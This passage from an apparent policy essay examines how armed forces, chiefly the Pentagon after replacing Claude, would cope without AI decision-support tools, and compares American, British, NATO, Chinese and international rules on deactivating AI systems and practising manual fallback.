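The Pentagon mainly replaced Claude with other AI models. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own computers. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that he was speaking as a supplier to the US military.

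Users disagreed about the replacements. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. A contractor had told Reuters in the spring that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the models changed between the two statements. A headquarters could find out which model is best for its own work by testing the old and new models on the same 200 past questions with known answers.

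The case shows that a large military can change models within months. It is much weaker evidence of how a military would cope with a sudden failure, because the old model kept running while the Pentagon prepared the new ones. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, throughout the transition. An enemy attack on a data centre could end access without any transition period. Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told the BBC that the delay showed these tools are "not just plug and play".

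Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several suppliers does make a force safer. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.1 percent. But the risks may not be independent. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that several of the new suppliers also said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could have the same dispute with more than one of them.

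According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk partly because the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of most companies that sell AI models, so the court's reasoning could apply to them too. An open-weight model on the Pentagon's own computers avoids much of this problem because the developer cannot change or take back that copy. The model still needs electricity and computing power, and its output may still be wrong.

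Manual work played a small part. The Excel searches are the only reported example, and even those might count as a fallback to simpler software if the spreadsheet did the filtering. Nobody has published how long the searches took or how many errors people made.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If the 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, manual planning took four hours of work per strike, compared with about 14 seconds with AI. If a force kept only one planner and then lost the software, that planner could plan two strikes in an eight-hour day.

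Daily habits at the Pentagon may be making it harder to return to manual work. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn to use the tools, which is reasonable, but a team that follows the rule every day never finds out how good its work is without AI.

### Practising without the software

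Armed forces publish little about how well their staffs plan or choose targets after losing their digital tools. American forces have jammed satellite navigation in large exercises, including the Air Force's Red Flag exercise in Nevada in 2018. Such jamming mainly tests whether crews can navigate and fight without GPS, and a staff could do well while still using its planning software.

The closest published score for fallback performance is the 48 percent that unaided crews scored in DASH 3, but those crews served as a comparison for the software and had not just lost a system they used every day. Millennium Challenge 2002 tested couriers and signal lamps, but in little more than a prepared first strike.

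A civilian case is more encouraging. In June 2017 malware disabled most of the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had worked without them for ten days and still handled about 80 percent of the usual volume. That figure may be generous, since he had reason to praise his staff. Their work also suited manual methods, because the ships were already sailing and each container has a number painted on it. A targeting cell could find manual work harder, because it may lose its only list of targets along with its software.

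In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Air Force major Amanda Collazzo argues that officer education should restrict AI because leaders must be able to work through problems when it is unavailable or compromised. Her argument is sensible but general, and commanders need figures for their own headquarters.

A cell that makes 80 decisions a day with AI and 20 without it could work without AI for one unannounced day every three months. It would lose 60 decisions each time, or 240 a year, which is less than 1 percent of its output. In peacetime, these would only be practice decisions. Someone outside the cell should score the 20 decisions it still makes, because half of them could be bad.

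On the first attempt, the officers would probably make fewer than 20 decisions. If they spend three of their ten hours finding the printed files and working out who is in charge, they will have time for only 14. The commander then has to make the switch faster or cut six more decisions from her list.

Some of these days should begin with a fault instead of an outage, because a cell that switches to paper within ten minutes of an outage may still follow a false map for two days. The organisers could leave the software running, change the locations of a few targets, and measure how long the cell takes to notice. They would need to keep the altered data well away from real weapons.

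## What defence plans and rules say about working without AI

A commander can choose to hold unannounced days without software, but she is more likely to do so if a rule requires it. Most rules on military AI cover how to stop a system that goes wrong rather than how to work without it. A headquarters that switches off faulty targeting software avoids the software's mistakes, but it may still have 80 decisions to make that day.

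The rules also differ in how binding they are. A defence ministry must follow a law until legislators change it. Its own directives bind its staff, but the ministry can amend or waive them. Most international declarations on military AI are political promises, with no penalty for breaking them.

### What American rules require when a system fails

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

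Asking the operator for input helps only if the operator can give a useful answer. The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators know what the system can do, and to make sure they understand its limits when an enemy interferes with it. But it does not require anyone to show that operators could do the job without the system.

The directive's definition of "failure" explains part of this. It includes jamming, decoys and software errors, so it covers most of what could go wrong in a war. But minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the main worry is a weapon that hits the wrong thing. A unit that switches off a faulty weapon and then cannot find targets by hand has complied with the directive.

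The directive leaves out separate decision-support programs such as Maven because they are not weapons. But it does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which can include software that points out potential targets to an operator or prioritizes selected ones. The directive therefore applies when a missile battery's own computer ranks the targets, but probably not when the same code runs at headquarters and sends the battery a list, even though the crew may rely on that list just as much.

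The US secretary of defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be "governable", which means engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

In theory this principle covers Maven, but only when the system behaves in unintended ways. Being able to deactivate Maven doesn't help if a drone has destroyed the data centre. The principle might not have helped at Minab either, where the known error was in the database.

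### Exercises without AI under the 2026 strategy

The January 2026 strategy discourages practice without AI. Under the Department of War's memorandum, exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" are referred to the official who reviews the department's programmes and who may adjust the exercises' funding. A commander who plans a week of manual work could therefore lose funding.

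She could get around this by using AI for three days and then switching it off. That might be a better exercise, because the staff would lose a tool in the middle of their work, as they would in a war. But she would get no credit for this under the memorandum. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the flagship projects deploy AI and how long their operating cycles take, but not on how well staff perform without AI.

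Funding for AI tools will also depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. This is a sensible way to get rid of software that nobody needs, but a simple program kept for emergencies would show little use or effect until an emergency happened.

One part of the strategy helps with fallbacks, though not for staff who have to work with printed files. Programme managers have to buy modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. Hegseth also wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. A force that changes models every month should find it easier to replace one that a supplier withdraws, as the Pentagon had to do with Claude.

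The memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive a duty to practise working manually if the Pentagon set it in one of its own directives, but not if Congress set it in an act.

### What Congress has passed and what it has proposed

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy covers only nuclear decisions, and the act does not specify how people should make them if a warning system fails.

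The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 became law in December 2025. LawAI, a legal research organisation, singles out five of its AI provisions, including a steering committee on the future of AI, security requirements for AI purchases and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Another provision requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). An assessment team could usefully ask what each system's users would do without it. But the five provisions are mainly about overseeing, testing and securing AI.

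The clearest American requirement to be able to work without AI is in a bill that has not become law, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Kelly introduced it on 4 June. It would require "regular proficiency assessments in manual target identification, threat assessment, and engagement procedures" to make sure operators can carry out missions by other means when autonomous systems are "unavailable or unreliable". That wording covers systems that are still running but should not be trusted, as well as those that have stopped.

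The bill would also require training without satellite navigation and with poor communications, and retraining when the software changes. It would let operators report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of punishment. This could help a duty officer deciding whether to switch to manual operation.

The bill also has weaknesses. It requires fail-safe mechanisms for manual control only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". It requires skills tests without that qualification, but does not specify how often they should happen or what counts as passing. A service could claim to comply by asking each operator to identify one tank in good light every two years. A stronger rule would set a number, such as 20 acceptable decisions a day from a cell that normally makes 80.

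It is also unclear how far the bill would apply to decision support. Its stated purpose concerns autonomous weapons, but its requirements cover any "artificial intelligence capability", a term it does not define. Maven would fit the ordinary meaning of that term. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the bill is about the use of force and that Maven only gives advice.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the defence act for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to have a way for people to intervene, "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", and records of how they selected targets. The association's account of these requirements does not mention the tests of manual skills. If the committee dropped them, it removed the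 part that matters most to a headquarters, because manual controls are little use to an operator who has never used them.

The draft would ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

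On 22 July the House voted 219 to 206 to pass its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November Congress still had to agree on a final act, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The main obstacles are total spending and the war with Iran, so the AI provisions could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

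### British rules and NATO's principles

*Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2018 concept note from the British defence ministry's concepts centre, argued that military advantage would come from combining people and machines well. The note guides thinking about future forces but is not binding. The binding text is the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

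Unlike the American directive, JSP 936 explicitly covers decision-support tools, including those used to develop courses of action and plan logistics. It also requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", so a headquarters needs stronger evidence for software it cannot do without.

The ministry's most firmly worded rule requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Project teams must also analyse how a system could fail and reduce the effects of failure where possible.

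The language is softer on what people do without the system. Where AI advises an operator, teams "should" identify other sources of information and where those came from. This would help with verification, but it is only a recommendation. Teams "should" also plan for changes in the skills and number of people a system needs.

JSP 936 comes closest to requiring fallback practice where it says it is "essential" that training includes difficult cases that "trigger reversionary ways of working", meaning a return to an older or simpler method. Most readers would take this as an instruction, but because it uses neither "must" nor "should", a unit short of time could argue that the directive's own definitions do not make it compulsory. Even if it is compulsory, staff have to practise the fallback but do not have to reach any particular standard.

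JSP 936 also requires documents and images made with AI to be labelled as such. A label might have led readers of the false American report about a Chinese ship to question it sooner.

The cover note to JSP 936 describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects, because the ministry is still developing the supporting tools. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so. The ministry has to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review about now. The revised version could replace "essential" with "must" and specify how much work a unit must be able to complete without AI.

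The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a digital targeting web by 2027, which would connect sensors and weapons across the armed services so that any suitable weapon could strike what any sensor had found. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations. This increases the need for a rule requiring the services to practise with the web switched off. The natural place for that rule is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence describes as its principal framework for adopting AI safely.

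NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. Under the principle of "governability", which closely resembles the American one, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles are political commitments, but NATO's review board for data and AI has been developing a certification standard, which can be more specific. For example, it could require a supplier to show that staff can still read their target files when the software is off.

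### What Chinese military writers say about the commander's role

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) make the same argument about speed as American supporters of hyperwar. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for CNAS, Elsa Kania found that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human thought, forcing commanders to leave much of the decision-making to machines.

The PLA also hopes that software will make up for weak officers. For years its newspapers have criticised officers for the "five incapables", meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. If the network fails, such officers have little skill of their own to rely on.

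Other Chinese writers are much more cautious. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles whose writers worried that AI systems were hard to explain, that the PLA lacked good data, and that its networks and sensors were vulnerable to attack. These concerns, which the Chinese experts raised without prompting from Western critics, are reasons to keep people able to work without AI.

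The usual formula in Chinese writing is that people lead and machines assist. The reasons are political as well as military, since the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army and does not want to share it with software. A commander who approves whatever the machine suggests would still technically satisfy the formula, just as he could be "in the loop" in the American sense.

Journal articles show what PLA officers can publish, which may differ from what the PLA orders its units to do. China publishes far less of its military regulation than Britain or the United States does, so outsiders cannot tell whether PLA staffs have to practise without AI, and an adversary should not assume that they don't.

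China's public position on autonomous weapons also centres on whether people can stop them. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. Read literally, the paper treats a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five, so its makers could take it out of that category by adding a way to stop it.

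### International law and declarations

The oldest relevant rule is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The rule does not mention AI, but it applies whether a person or a machine selected the target. Although the United States has not ratified the protocol, its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

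The difficulty is that states generally judge what is "feasible" by what was practically possible in the circumstances at the time. If a force has cut its analysts and an attack is due in an hour, very little checking may be possible. The protocol does not clearly require the force to have kept more analysts. A rule requiring forces to maintain manual skills in peacetime would fill part of this gap, because it would make more checking feasible in a war.

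The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Governments that endorse it agree that users should have enough training to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no commitment to practise working without AI.

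President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful because China had not said this jointly with the United States before, but it is not a treaty and there is no means of checking compliance. It would also allow a leader to rely entirely on a warning computer when making the decision.

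In an earlier pledge, made in 2022, Britain, France and the United States went further, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warning that reaches a leader, as well as the order she gives. The first version of the Political Declaration, published in February 2023, included similar wording, but the final version, published that November, omitted it.

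The draft American defence act for 2027 is closer to the Lima statement. It would ban AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The experts who draft the instrument will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

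Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so one government can stop an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

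Even a strong treaty might not cover AI decision support. The talks concern autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross wants to ban those that are unpredictable and those that target people. A program that gives a commander a ranked list would normally fall outside both proposed bans. A strict treaty could increase reliance on such programs if forces kept a person to approve each strike and let software do everything before that.

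### Whether fallback rules would slow armed forces down

Planners who oppose more requirements have a serious argument. Testing and training take time from the people who introduce new systems, and an enemy without such rules may get the systems first. Hegseth wrote in the January memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about AI in general, but the claim also applies to fallback rules.

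The Pentagon also thinks its rules have fallen behind. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the department wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and asked whether its rules were keeping pace. Emil Michael answered that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited lessons from Iran and the threat from adversaries, and gave the example of a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. No manual fallback could do that job, so it would be a mistake to require one for every system.

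The opposing argument is that relying on AI without practising how to work without it creates a weakness that an enemy will look for. Chinese doctrine supports this. In a 2018 study for RAND, Jeffrey Engstrom described how the PLA plans to defeat an opponent by paralysing the connections between its forces, starting with the flow of information. Iran's attacks on commercial data centres suggest that a country much weaker than China can try something similar.

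Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI changes who has the authority to make decisions, as well as adding tools. If they are right, a force that waits until adoption is complete to consider fallbacks may find that the people who used to make those decisions have moved to other jobs.

How much a fallback rule slows a force depends on how the rule works. Suppose the cell that makes 80 decisions a day with AI and 20 without it would make only five, at a guess, if it had never practised working without AI. A rule that held back the software for 60 days while the staff prepared their fallback would lose 60 decisions a day, or 3,600 in total. Preparation saves 15 decisions on each day of an outage, so the software would have to be down for 240 days to make up for the delay.

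Another possible rule would let the cell start using the software at once but require four days a year without it. The cell would lose 240 decisions a year on those days. Practice would save 15 decisions on each day of an outage, so it would take 16 days of outages a year to make up for this. Many systems will not be down for that long. But this comparison counts all decisions equally, which understates the case for the rule. The commander can hold practice days in peacetime, whereas the enemy will try to cause an outage in the middle of a battle, when the 15 decisions saved could cover most of the requests from troops under attack.

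Headquarters can test how well staff work without AI on a fixed schedule, even if new models arrive every month, because a paper map works the same way whichever model they used the day before. These tests need not delay any release. If staff instead had to spend two weeks rehearsing a fallback for every monthly release, they would spend nearly half the year on it.

For many outages, money spent on a second data centre would do more good than money spent on preparing to work without AI. But a second data centre can share the first one's faults, so a force that can afford both should have both.

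The case against fallback rules is therefore strong when the rules delay new software or require a manual version of missile defence, but weak when they require only a few days of practice a year. Kelly's bill mostly requires practice of this sort, so it is harder to object to on grounds of speed. The table compares the bill with the other texts.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? | Must people be able to stop the system? | Must people be able to work without it? |
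|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon | Yes | No |
| US "governable" principle (2020) | Pentagon policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| US AI strategy (2026) | Within the Pentagon | Yes | Not addressed | No, and exercises without AI face a funding review |
| Kelly's bill (2026) | Not law | Arguably | Yes, where practicable | Yes, with regular tests but no set standard |
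| Senate draft defence act for 2027 | Not law | Arguably | Yes | Manual control, with no skills tests reported |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | The "must" parts, within the ministry | Yes | Yes | Fallback training is "essential", with no set standard |
| NATO principles (2021) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US–China statement (2024) | No | Only the final nuclear decision | Not addressed | No |
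| UN talks on autonomous weapons (2026) | Undecided | Probably not | Undecided | Undecided |
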